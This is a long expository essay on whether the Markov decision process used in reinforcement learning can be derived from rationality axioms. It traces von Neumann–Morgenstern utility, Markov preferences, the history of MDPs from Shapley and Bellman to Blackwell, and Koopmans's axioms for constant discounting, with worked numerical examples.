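# Can the Markov decision process be justified axiomatically as a model of general rationality?

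## What a Markov decision process assumes, and what expected utility theory supplies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. At each step the agent observes the state of its world, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. It aims to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less than earlier ones. Researchers developed the model in the 1950s for practical problems such as deciding when to replace a machine. Economists and ecologists adopted it, and it is now the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

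Much work in reinforcement learning also assumes that an MDP can represent any goal an agent might have, including arbitrary human preferences. One can test this assumption using decision theory, by writing down axioms that every rational agent's preferences should meet and checking whether the mathematics of the MDP follows from them.

### The model

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s,a) for each state and action, and a constant discount factor γ of at most 1. The agent multiplies the value of whatever comes one step later by γ.

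*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery has two states, high and low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or (when the battery is low) recharge. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. The chapter uses letters for most other quantities, and the round numbers below are only for illustration.

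| State | Action | Next state | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high or low, with probability 0.5 each | 2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 |
| low | search | low with probability 0.5; otherwise rescue, then high | −0.5 |
| low | wait | low | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 0 |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "search when high, recharge when low". The value function V of a policy gives, for each starting state, the expected discounted sum of rewards that the policy will bring. After one step the agent again faces a future of the same kind, so the values satisfy a recursion, the Bellman equation:

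V(s) = R(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

Here a is the action that the policy picks in s, and E averages over the possible next states. For the policy just mentioned, with γ = 0.9, the equation gives

V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 V(high) + 0.5 V(low)]
V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high)

and the solution is about 13.8 for high and 12.4 for low. No other policy does better. But lower γ to 0.5 and the best policy changes: the robot now searches until its battery runs low and then waits in that state for ever, because a step spent recharging costs more than the discounted gain from later searches. The office, the battery and the rewards are all as before. The discount factor is therefore part of the description of what the agent wants, just as the rewards are.

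In *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, Puterman and Chan (2022) separate the decision process from the decision maker's preferences over sequences of rewards. They first define the states, actions, probabilities and rewards, then discuss those preferences and offer criteria for comparing policies: the expected total reward, the expected discounted total and the long-run average.

### Five commitments in one formula

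Under the discounted criterion, the agent maximises

E[R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …]

A general justification of the MDP has to earn five things that this line takes for granted.

The E at the front means that the agent judges an uncertain future by its probability-weighted average. Puterman and Chan illustrate this with a choice between $100 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $200. If the rewards are dollars, the agent must be indifferent. Someone who prefers the sure $100 may still be averaging, but on a different scale. The square root of dollars, for example, gives 10 for the sure sum and about 7.1 for the gamble. The agent must therefore average some quantity, but it need not be money. An agent that judged each gamble by its worst outcome would violate this requirement.

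An MDP also assumes that every good and every harm can be traded against the others at some rate, because the reward R is a single number. In a fantasy game where an action might earn a sword, a shield and a vial of potion, a scalar reward assigns each item a number and leaves the player indifferent between bundles with the same total. An agent that ranks safety strictly above profit has no such rate, since no profit would compensate it for even the smallest extra risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes an axiomatic framework for MDPs with these "lexicographic" preferences, in which a lower-ranked concern only breaks ties.

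Adding up rewards over time is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose a single coin toss could decide whether a person lives in comfort or poverty for the rest of their life, or a new toss could decide it for each year separately. The odds in any single year are the same under both arrangements, so an agent that adds up yearly rewards must be indifferent between them. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) states more generally that time-additive preferences ignore any change in how outcomes at different dates depend on each other, as long as the odds at each date stay the same. Anyone who prefers the yearly toss is therefore not maximising a sum of this form.

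Weighting rewards by powers of γ commits the agent to one discount factor at all times and in all circumstances. *Dynamic Programming* notes that many empirical studies have refuted a constant rate as a description of how people discount, though that does not settle how a rational agent should. One reasonable interpretation of γ comes from Puterman and Chan, who show that discounting is equivalent to adding up undiscounted rewards in a process that may stop at any step with probability 1 − γ. Their example is a foraging animal that a predator may kill whatever the animal decides. Constancy is a strong assumption here, because if the choice of feeding ground affected the danger, the chance of survival, and therefore the discount factor, would vary with the state and the action.

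Finally, R depends only on the current state and action. What happened earlier can affect the reward for a step only if the state records it.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. The paper treats a reward as a piece of syntax whose meaning lies in the preferences it represents. Without further conditions, those preferences do not determine how rewards combine over time. On this view, a justification of the Markov decision process has to start with preferences and derive the rewards from them.

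The model for such a derivation is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Write L ≿ M when the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, and L ~ M when it is indifferent. The expression pL + (1−p)N stands for a lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise. The four conditions, or vNM axioms, are:

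- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≿ M or M ≿ L (or both).
- Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- Independence: for any N and any p strictly between 0 and 1, L ≿ M exactly when pL + (1−p)N ≿ pM + (1−p)N.
- Continuity: if L ≿ M ≿ N, then there is some probability p for which pL + (1−p)N ~ M.

Independence is the least obvious of these. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, explain it with a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at. The agent chooses between L and M, and gets its choice if the coin came up tails, but gets N if it came up heads. Since the choice matters only after tails, an agent that prefers L to M should choose L. Decision theorists have long argued over the axioms, and over independence in particular.

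The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Results that match a list of axioms to a kind of numerical function are called representation theorems. The theorem does not require the agent to calculate or even know u, only to choose as if it did.

The proof builds u from indifferences between outcomes and gambles. Suppose the robot's designer cares only about whether the day ends with a full bin, a half-full bin, or the robot stranded. Set u(full) = 1 for the best outcome and u(stranded) = 0 for the worst. By continuity, the designer is indifferent between a half-full bin for certain and some gamble between full and stranded. If that gamble has an 80 per cent chance of full and a 20 per cent chance of stranded, then u(half) = 0.8. Now take a lottery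 with even chances of half-full and stranded. By independence, the designer can replace the half-full bin with its equivalent gamble, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of full and a 60 per cent chance of stranded. The lottery's utility is therefore 0.4, the average of 0.8 and 0. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the designer prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the best one.

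The starting values of 1 and 0 were an arbitrary choice of zero and unit. With 100 for full and −20 for stranded, the same indifference puts the half-full bin at 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−20) = 76, and the ranking of lotteries doesn't change. Any function u′ = αu + β with α > 0 gives the same ranking by expected utility, and no other function does, so utility is said to be unique up to positive affine transformation. Ratios between utility differences are meaningful because they are the same for all these functions. On either scale here, the step from stranded to half-full is four times the step from half-full to full.

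The theorem therefore justifies both taking expectations and using a single scale. The continuity axiom rules out an agent that puts safety strictly first. A designer who would accept no risk of stranding, however small, in exchange for a fuller bin could not name a probability, such as the 80 per cent, at which the gamble is exactly as good as the safe option.

### From single outcomes to whole histories

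The theorem assumes nothing about time. Its outcomes can be anything, including complete histories of states and actions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies it to such histories to study Sutton's "reward hypothesis", the claim that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a received scalar signal. If preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the four axioms, each history h gets a utility u(h), but the utilities of different histories need not be related. With two states and two actions there are more than a million possible histories of ten steps, and the theorem allows a separate utility for each. In an MDP with the same states and actions, four rewards and a discount factor determine all of these utilities.

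A two-step example shows the gap. A canteen offers fish or meat each day, and a diner who dislikes repetition assigns utility 3 to fish-then-meat and meat-then-fish, and utility 1 to fish twice and meat twice. Ranking lotteries over these histories by expected utility satisfies all four axioms, but no rewards for the two dishes reproduce this ranking under any discount factor. The discounted sums for the two repetitive histories add up to (1+γ)(R(fish) + R(meat)), and so do those for the two varied histories, but the utilities add up to 2 for the repetitive pair and 6 for the varied pair. A positive affine transformation of the utilities does not help, because the varied pair would still have the higher total.

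Any utility function over histories can be written as a sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is the history h followed by the step t. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so the reward hypothesis holds trivially. But the reward for a step then depends on everything that preceded it. For the diner, fish after meat would earn a different reward from fish after fish. Assuming that utility is a sum of rewards therefore restricts preferences only if each reward must also depend on the current step alone, and Bowling and colleagues need a further axiom to get such rewards.

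The diner's choice today does not affect tomorrow's menu, so the present state is enough to predict the future, which is what makes a world Markov. Preferences are Markov only if the present state is also enough to evaluate the future, and here it is not, because the value of tomorrow's fish depends on what the diner ate today. A state that also recorded the previous dish would be enough for both prediction and evaluation.

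A state that suffices for prediction is easily assumed to suffice for evaluation, partly because textbooks combine the two properties. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the current state and action must determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. Such a state does suffice for evaluation, but only because the definition includes the reward among the things to be predicted. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh separate the two properties. They find it reasonable that the present state in a Markov world should contain everything needed to compare futures, but they have to add this as a separate axiom because the vNM axioms allow an agent in the same state to prefer different continuations after different pasts. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, considers decision makers whose tastes change with their wealth or habits. For them,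 the relevant state may be the entire history even when the physical state is Markov.

### A task and a theory of rationality

None of this need trouble an engineer, because the problem itself can determine the form of the model. A firm that knows the cost of a breakdown and of a new machine can write its rewards in money, add them up as it would bills, and discount them at the interest rate. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* likewise treats reward as something outside the agent that defines its task. The chapter also proposes that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour can be reduced to actions, states and rewards. It supports this proposal with a record of useful applications, but concedes that the framework may not represent every such problem usefully.

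A general justification must start from the preferences of an arbitrary rational agent, without assuming a reward, and prove that they have the form of an expected sum of rewards with a constant discount factor. Any agent whose preferences lacked that form would then have to violate some requirement of rationality, and the diner who likes variety does not obviously violate one.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that, as far as he could tell, no study, "including this one", had given a direct axiomatic justification of the MDP as a model for general rationality. This did not surprise him, because the MDP had historically been a tool for particular tasks. It is fairly easy to show that an agent with MDP preferences obeys a list of rationality axioms, and Pitis did so for his own list. Justifying the MDP requires the converse, that any agent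 obeying the axioms has MDP preferences, and this is false for his list. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) likewise describes the standard reinforcement learning model as more restrictive than the axioms require. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, also fell short of justifying the standard MDP, which has a fixed discount factor. From the vNM axioms and a condition of consistency between earlier and later preferences, he derived a discount factor that may differ from one state and action to the next.

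## The MDP as a tool for problems with known costs, 1953 to 1965

The mathematicians who developed the MDP used payments between players, repair bills and the profits of a mail-order firm as rewards. These amounts existed before anyone modelled the decision, and adding them up was ordinary bookkeeping.

### Payments in a game that may stop

The first paper of this period is *Stochastic Games* (1953), by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Two players, A and B, move together through a finite set of positions. At each position, each player chooses a move without seeing the other's choice. B then pays A an amount that depends on the position and the two moves (if the amount is negative, A pays B), and chance either ends the game or sends it to another position. The reward is a payment fixed by the rules, and A's objective is the sum of these payments because A keeps whatever B pays.

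An endless series of payments could add up to infinity. Shapley avoids this by giving the game a positive probability of stopping after every move. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*, goes through the argument. If no payment is larger than M and the probability of stopping is always at least s, the players reach the second step with probability at most 1 − s, the third with probability at most (1 − s)², and so on. The expected total is therefore at most

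M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s

The same shrinkage gives each position a definite value. These values can be found by guessing one for every position, then recalculating each as the next payment plus the guessed value of the position that follows, with both players choosing their best moves. Each recalculation multiplies the largest gap between two sets of guesses by at most 1 − s, so repeating it leads to the same values from any starting guess. Shapley also showed that each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current position.

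*Stochastic Games* points out that if one player never has more than one move available, the game becomes a problem for a single decision maker. The risk of stopping then acts as a discount, as it did for the foraging animal. If that risk is always s, the result is an MDP with a discount factor of 1 − s. Shapley let the risk vary with the position and the moves, so his model was more general than the MDP in this respect.

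### Bellman's machine

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation in California, came to the MDP through the problem of when to replace industrial equipment. He had invented dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem of many steps by relating it to the same problem with one step fewer. He applied the method to equipment replacement in *Notes in the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1955) and took up a more complicated version of the problem in *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957).

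Bellman considered a machine that makes one item after another. Each time, it may make a perfect item, make a defective one, or break down, with probabilities that depend on its age. Several parts can cause trouble, and the state records how many items the machine has made since someone last examined each one. The operator can carry on, inspect a part, repair only the immediate fault, or replace parts without inspecting them. These operations cost money, as do defective items and breakdowns. Bellman wanted the policy with the lowest expected cost per item.

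He began with the expected cost of making N items. Let f_N(i) be the lowest such cost starting from state i, b_i(q) the expected immediate cost of decision q, and a_ij(q) the probability that q leads to state j. Then

f_N(i) = min over q of [b_i(q) + Σ_j a_ij(q) f_{N−1}(j)]

This formula can add costs without assuming anything about anyone's preferences over time, because the bill for N items is the bill for the first plus the bill for the rest. It has no discount factor. Bellman proved that for large N the total grows in proportion to N, at a rate that does not depend on the starting state, and that the best policy settles into a steady one. His proof assumes that every decision leaves some chance of moving from any state to any other in a single step. He noted that weaker conditions would be enough, provided that the states form one connected system.

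### When to replace a worn machine

A smaller problem of the same kind can be solved by hand. A good machine earns 10 per period and has a 1/2 probability of being worn by the next period. If the firm keeps a worn machine, the machine earns 2 and stays worn. Replacing it costs 8, and the firm then starts the next period with a good machine.

Write G and W for the values of a good and a worn machine. If the firm always replaces a worn machine,

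G = 10 + γ(½G + ½W)
W = −8 + γG

With γ = 0.9, the solution is about 44.1 for G and 31.7 for W. Keeping a worn machine forever brings 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9² × 2 + … = 20, so replacing it is better. With γ = 0.5, a worn machine is worth 4 if the firm keeps it and −1.6 under the policy of always replacing, so the firm should keep it.

The two policies are equally good when γ = 10/13, or about 0.77. A firm that pays interest at a rate r per period has a discount factor of 1/(1 + r), so the threshold is an interest rate of 30 per cent per period. Below that rate the firm should replace its worn machines, and above it the firm should keep them. The firm can find the earnings and the replacement cost in its accounts and get the interest rate from its bank.

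### Howard and the catalogues

Ronald Howard worked on a problem of this type for Sears, Roebuck and Company, which had to decide which customers should receive catalogues. As Howard (2002) recalls, the model had about 50 states, with transitions once a season. The reward for each transition was its marginal profit minus the cost of the catalogues mailed. He could estimate the transition probabilities from records in the company's addressing system.

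The best policy differed from the one Sears had been using. It also differed from the policy with the highest expected immediate return, because a mailing could affect a customer's later purchases. Howard's model predicted that profitability would rise by a few per cent, worth several million dollars a year. Sears first tried the policy on a group of customers whose purchases it monitored closely, then applied it to all its customers, and the results closely matched the predictions. This was good evidence for the transition probabilities and the profit forecasts, but it did not test the objective, since nobody at Sears doubted that the company wanted more profit.

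Howard found the policy by value iteration, which is Shapley's repeated recalculation for a single decision maker. On computers with vacuum tubes this was slow, and he spent about six months looking for a more direct method. The result was policy iteration, which Howard (1960) published in the book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*. It alternates between two steps:

1. Work out the value of every state under the current policy by solving its linear equations.
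2. In each state, look for an action that would do better if the agent took it once and then returned to the current policy. If there is one, change the policy to use it.

In the replacement problem with γ = 0.9, suppose the first policy is never to replace. A worn machine is then worth 20 and a good one about 34.5. Replacing a worn machine once would give −8 + 0.9 × 34.5, or about 23.1, which is more than 20, so the policy changes to replacing worn machines. The values become 31.7 and 44.1, and keeping a worn machine for one more period would give only 2 + 0.9 × 31.7, or about 30.6. No change improves the policy any further, so the calculation stops. With finitely many states and actions, it always ends at a best policy, because there are finitely many policies and each new one is better than the last.

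Value iteration from a starting guess of zero takes longer. Its estimates for a good and a worn machine are 10 and 2 after one round, 15.4 and 3.8 after two, and 18.6 and 5.9 after three. Replacing the worn machine first becomes the better choice in the third round, and the estimates take dozens more rounds to get close to 44.1 and 31.7.

The Sears work was confidential, so Howard's book used invented examples, including a toymaker, a taxi driver, a baseball team and a car owner deciding when to trade in. The taxi driver works in three towns and can cruise for passengers, queue at a stand or, in two of the towns, wait for a radio call. The reward is the income from each trip after expenses. In the baseball example the reward is runs rather than money. Under the rules of the game, every run counts equally and a team's score is the sum of its runs.

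### The discount factor as a price

The statistician David Blackwell set out the model in nearly its modern form in *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962). The reward is an immediate income i(s,a), and a discount factor β, less than 1, is part of the problem specification. One unit of income n steps ahead is worth βⁿ now.

When β comes from an interest rate, there is a good argument for using it whatever the owner's tastes. Suppose a firm can borrow and lend at 5 per cent, and must choose between 100 today and 108 next year. Even an impatient owner does better with the 108, because the firm can borrow about 102.9 against it today. An owner who prefers more money to less should therefore choose the income with the higher present value, and can then borrow or save to spend it at any time.

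This argument fails if the firm pays more to borrow than it earns on savings, or cannot borrow at all, because the owner's patience then matters again. If interest rates change from year to year, so does the discount factor. Even a constant interest rate gives a constant discount factor only when every step lasts equally long. Howard's *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures* (1964) dealt with systems that stay in a state for a random length of time. In such a system, a year's stay should reduce the value of later income more than a month's stay.

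Using expected income also has a practical justification in many of these problems. Sears had so many customers that its average profit per customer would probably be close to the expected figure, even though nobody could predict what a particular customer would buy. A small firm that one breakdown could bankrupt cannot rely on this averaging, so it may reasonably pay for an early replacement that lowers its expected income.

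In these problems a good policy can also ignore the past, because past events affect income only through the current state. Suppose someone observes both x and y before choosing an action a, but the income u(y,a) depends only on y and a. In a 1964 paper whose abstract appears in Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell proved that if x and y come from a known probability distribution, letting the choice depend on x gains nothing. His 1965 paper *Discounted Dynamic Programming* extended the theory of discounted problems from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones. Blackwell took the form of the income function as given in both papers. If a decision maker cared about x for its own sake, like a diner who does not want yesterday's dish again, income would also depend on x and the proof would not apply.

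### Totals, averages and discount factors near 1

This work did not require discounting. Howard calculated the Sears policy for both discounted profit and average profit per period. According to *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*, Howard and Alan Manne had each proposed a method for minimising the average cost of holding stock. The paper adapted both methods to the discounted case.

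The replacement problem shows how these criteria differ. Without discounting, the best expected total over N ≥ 2 periods is 4N + 8 if the firm starts with a good machine and 4N − 4 if it starts with a worn one. Both totals grow by 4 per period, the steady growth that Bellman proved for his own class of problems. The best decision depends on how many periods are left. With two left, the firm should keep a worn machine, because keeping it earns 2 + 2 = 4 and replacing it earns only −8 + 10 = 2. With three or more left, it should replace the machine.

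If N has no limit, the totals become infinite and no longer distinguish between policies, but the long-run average still does. A firm that always replaces has a good machine two thirds of the time, so it averages ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 8 = 4 per period. A firm that never replaces averages 2.

But anything that happens for only a limited time has no effect on the average. A firm that kept its worn machine for a thousand periods and only then began replacing would also average 4 in the long run, although the delay would cost it 2 per period, or 2,000 in all. Blackwell ruled out such policies by treating a discount factor of 1 as the limit of factors below 1. A policy is now called Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. In the example, replacing at once is best for every γ between 10/13 and 1, so it is Blackwell optimal and the thousand-period delay is not.

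*Normalized Markov Decision Chains I; Sensitive Discount Optimality* (1975) states the same requirement in financial terms, as maximising discounted reward at all sufficiently small positive interest rates. When the decision maker cannot fully observe the state, a Blackwell optimal policy may not exist. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* gives an example and proves that there are always policies arbitrarily close to Blackwell optimal.

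Dynamic programming does not even need a sum. In Bellman (1954) the aim is to maximise a function R of the state p that a system reaches after N steps, and nothing that happens on the way counts. If action k turns state p into T_k(p), the best achievable result satisfies

f_N(p) = max over k of f_{N−1}(T_k(p))

Planning backwards works here without adding rewards at any step, because the best continuation depends only on the state reached. Adding up rewards is a separate assumption, which Bellman made when the problem was about a running total of costs.

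Operations researchers in this period chose between a total, an average and a discounted sum based on practical details of the problem, such as how long the machine would run and what it cost to borrow. Economists later looked for axioms to justify undiscounted criteria.

### Costs that engineers choose

Bellman's book *Dynamic Programming* (1957) names the control of engineering systems and mathematical economics as fields of application. In optimal control theory, which developed in the same years, the state might be the position and velocity of a rocket, and the action might be the thrust of its engines. Time is often continuous, so an integral of costs replaces the sum and a differential equation replaces the Bellman equation.

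Some control problems have a natural cost, such as the fuel burned or the time taken to reach a target. In many others, the engineer penalises the square of the distance from a desired path and adds a penalty for the effort used. Squares are convenient because, when the system's equations are linear, the best action is a linear function of the state. But the engineer cannot look up how many units of fuel a metre of error is worth, as one could look up the price of a new machine. To control a rocket, for example, the engineer picks a weight, computes the resulting policy and looks at how the rocket would behave. If it would burn too much fuel, the engineer raises the penalty on effort and tries again. The engineer is therefore choosing the cost to get the desired behaviour.

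## Axioms for discounted sums when the future is certain, 1928 to 1972

Someone deciding how much to save has to weigh comfort in old age against comfort now, with no given rate for converting one into the other. Economists have modelled such a person as maximising a discounted sum. Paul Samuelson assumed this form in 1937, and Tjalling Koopmans derived it from axioms on preference in 1960 and 1972. Both left out chance, so their agents know exactly what each choice will bring in every future period.

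### Samuelson's formula

Samuelson was trying to measure utility, and choices over time were only his instrument. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, reconstructs the method. A person receives a sum of money, spends it gradually and earns interest at a rate r on whatever is left. Suppose they maximise the total over time of

U(x)e^(−πt)

where x is the rate of spending at time t, U is the satisfaction it brings, and π is a constant rate of discount. Then the marginal utility of spending at time t must be proportional to e^((π−r)t), so an observer who knows π and r can work out the shape of U from the record of spending. To find π, the observer varies the interest rate until the person spends at a steady pace. At that point r equals π.

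Samuelson made the discount rate constant for simplicity. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises such an integral, because satisfaction at each moment would then depend only on consumption at that moment. He thought limitations like this almost certainly spoiled the analysis even as theory. The formula still became economists' standard model of choice over time, though he had offered no argument that a rational person should follow it.

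### From postulates to a recursion

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), Koopmans set out to show that impatience follows from simple postulates about preferences over an infinite future. He wanted axioms on preferences over time that would yield a discounted sum. According to HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, he followed the example of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

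His agent compares programmes. A programme x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) lists what the agent consumes in every period, for ever. Write (a, x) for the programme that starts with a and then continues with x, one period later than before. A utility function U represents the agent's ranking of programmes, and it has to meet five conditions:

- Continuity: a small enough change in a programme makes only a small change in its utility.
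- Sensitivity: in at least one case, changing only the first period's consumption changes the utility of the programme.
- Limited non-complementarity: if (a, x) ≿ (b, x) for one continuation x, the same holds for every continuation. Likewise, if (a, x) ≿ (a, y) for one first-period consumption a, the same holds for every other.
- Stationarity: (a, x) ≿ (a, y) exactly when x ≿ y.
- Best and worst programmes: there is a programme that no other beats, and one that beats no other.

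The first consequence is a recursion, and Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, give a short proof of it. Pick any continuation z and define u(a) = U(a, z). If u(a) = u(b), the agent is indifferent between a and b when z follows, so by limited non-complementarity it is indifferent between them whatever follows. The first period therefore affects the utility of a programme only through the number u(a). Now take two continuations with U(x) = U(y). By stationarity the agent is also indifferent between (a, x) and (a, y), so the future affects utility only through the number U(x). Hence some function W combines the two numbers:

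U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = W(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …))

Because U is continuous, W is too, and sensitivity ensures that u is not constant. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy with no randomness is the special case W(u, U) = u + γU.

Nothing so far makes W a sum. Becker and Boyd discuss a utility function in which the weight on the future depends on what the agent consumes now. In a simple version, each level of consumption has a number d between 0 and 1, lower for better consumption, and

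U(x₁, x₂, …) = −d(x₁) + d(x₁)U(x₂, x₃, …)

Let d be 0.5 for a lavish period, 0.6 for an ordinary one and 0.8 for a modest one. Living lavishly forever then has utility −1, and living modestly forever has utility −4. The table compares two ways of spending the first two periods.

| First two periods | Utility if every later period is lavish | Utility if every later period is modest |
|---|---|---|
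| lavish, then modest | −1.30 | −2.50 |
| ordinary, then ordinary | −1.32 | −2.40 |

The agent prefers to start with the lavish period if its future is lavish, but prefers two ordinary periods if its future is modest. A discounted sum with a constant factor cannot reproduce this reversal, because a given future adds the same amount to both rows. Yet the agent satisfies all five of the 1960 postulates. Its preferences still have the form of a reward plus a discounted future, but the discount factor depends on what the agent does.

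Other recursive utilities are less like a sum. For example, an agent that judges a programme by its worst period has W(u, U) = min(u, U). It satisfies the recursion but not stationarity, because it may prefer one future to another yet become indifferent between them when both follow a first period worse than any period in either.

### From a recursion to a sum

In 1972 Koopmans derived the discounted sum by strengthening the independence between periods. Becker and Boyd state the extra condition that if (a, b, x) ≿ (c, d, x) for one continuation x, then the same ranking holds for every continuation. The agent's trade-offs between today and tomorrow therefore cannot depend on anything from the third period onwards, a condition that the example in the table violates.

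Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a simpler set of axioms and a complete proof. They keep this condition, under the name initial-tradeoff independence, and they keep stationarity. The proof starts by using stationarity to move independence along the time line. If trade-offs between periods 1 and 2 do not depend on the rest of the programme, then neither do trade-offs between periods 2 and 3, or 3 and 4. Stationarity also makes the ranking of futures independent of the periods before them. A theorem that the economist William Gorman published in 1968 shows that these overlapping pairs are enough to make every set of periods independent of the others. For programmes that eventually settle at a constant level α, there is then a sum that represents the agent's preferences:

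f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_T(x_T) + (a term for α)

Independence makes the total utility of a programme a sum, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, but each period could still have its own utility function. Stationarity requires that delaying every programme by one period leave their ranking unchanged, so f₂(x₁) + f₃(x₂) + … must rank programmes in the same way as the original sum. Two such sums can differ only in their zero and unit. Once every function has the same zero point, there is therefore a single positive number γ with f₂ = γf₁, f₃ = γf₂ and so on. If we write u for f₁, the utility functions for successive periods are u, γu, γ²u and so on, which means that the discount rate is constant.

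It remains to show that γ is less than 1. Let R(α) be the value of consuming α for ever. The first period contributes u(α) and the rest is the same future one period later, so

R(α) = u(α) + γR(α)

If γ were 1, u(α) would have to be zero for every α, which sensitivity forbids. If γ were more than 1, R(α) would equal u(α)/(1 − γ), with a negative denominator, so an agent that liked cake better than bread on any finite number of days would rather have bread for ever than cake for ever. Bleichrodt and colleagues exclude such preferences with an axiom of "tail robustness", which lets the far future matter only a little. If an agent prefers a programme x to consuming β for ever, there must be some date such that, when β replaces everything in x from that date or any later one, the agent still prefers the altered programme to consuming β for ever.

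A last step extends the sum to programmes that never become constant. Bleichrodt and colleagues found a flaw in Koopmans's analysis of this step. He meant his preferences to cover every possible programme, which rules out unbounded utility. If utility could grow without limit, some programme's utility would grow faster than discounting shrinks it, making the total infinite. Their version allows unbounded utility and excludes such programmes. An MDP with finitely many states and actions avoids this difficulty because its rewards are bounded.

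### Meals and apples

Samuelson's worry about assuming that satisfaction depends only on the present moment applies directly to the independence axioms. The economist John Hicks raised it in 1965, arguing that consumption in neighbouring periods should be strongly complementary, so that what a person would give up for more in one period should depend on what they will have just before and just after.

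The diner who dislikes repetition might value fish at 11 and meat at 10, with either losing 6 when it repeats the previous day's dish. The diner adds up enjoyment with a discount factor of 0.9. Soup always follows on the third day, so later meals don't affect the comparison. If tomorrow's dish is meat, fish today gives 11 + 0.9 × 10 = 20 and meat today gives 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6. If tomorrow's dish is fish, meat today gives 10 + 0.9 × 11 = 19.9 and fish today gives 11 + 0.9 × 5 = 15.5. The better dish today depends on tomorrow's dish, so the diner violates even the limited non-complementarity of 1960.

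The same diner violates stationarity. They prefer fish to meat as a first meal, but if the first meal is fish, they prefer meat as the second. Yet the diner has made no error of reasoning, can plan the whole week in advance, and will stick to the plan as long as they remember what they ate. It is hard to see what a critic could advise them to change other than their taste for variety.

The usual argument for stationarity is that violating it can lead people to abandon their plans. In HET Website's illustration of the axiom, anyone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow should also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. Suppose someone would take the one apple today, but plans to wait until day 31 for two. If they still prefer one apple immediately to two a day later when day 30 arrives, they will abandon their plan and take one. Samuelson had noticed that a constant discount rate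 avoids this, because a person who discounts afresh from each new moment still makes the decisions they planned at the start.

Dynamic consistency supports stationarity only if the agent ranks futures by the same rule whatever the date. Suppose that on Monday an agent gives an apple a weight of 1 on Monday, 0.4 on Tuesday and 0.3 on Wednesday, and that it keeps the same weights for the same days all week. It prefers one apple on Monday to two on Tuesday (1 against 0.8), but two on Wednesday to one on Tuesday (0.6 against 0.4). This violates stationarity. Yet on Tuesday it still prefers to wait for Wednesday's two apples, so it never abandons a plan. An agent with good reasons to treat particular dates differently need not rank futures by the same rule at every date.

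The discounted sum describes people's choices poorly. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviewed three decades of research and described "anomalies", regular patterns of choice that the model does not predict. For example, many people like a sequence of outcomes to improve over time, and they discount different kinds of goods at different rates. The discount rates that researchers inferred also varied widely from study to study. Some of that variation may have little to do with time preference, since someone who takes $100 now over $110 next year may need the money now or doubt that the $110 will ever come.

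These findings cannot show whether a rational agent should maximise a discounted sum. People also misjudge probabilities, but nobody changes the probability calculus because of it. Nor would the axioms become requirements of reason if everybody obeyed them. However, Frederick and colleagues observe that people do not generally regard the anomalies as mistakes they would want to correct. Someone who discovers that they have added up a bill wrongly does want to correct it. This difference is some evidence that the axioms express a taste rather than a requirement of reason, although people can be wrong about what counts as a mistake.

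### Whether to discount at all

The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey attacked discounting long before Koopmans derived it. In his 1928 paper on saving, which Becker and Boyd quote, he called it a practice that is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". He was objecting to pure time preference, which gives a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. Interest on savings and the risk of dying before the benefit arrives are separate reasons for giving it less weight. Becker and Boyd add that Ramsey seems to have objected more to discounting by a social planner, who weighs other people's interests, than to discounting by private individuals, and that he studied models of people who discount.

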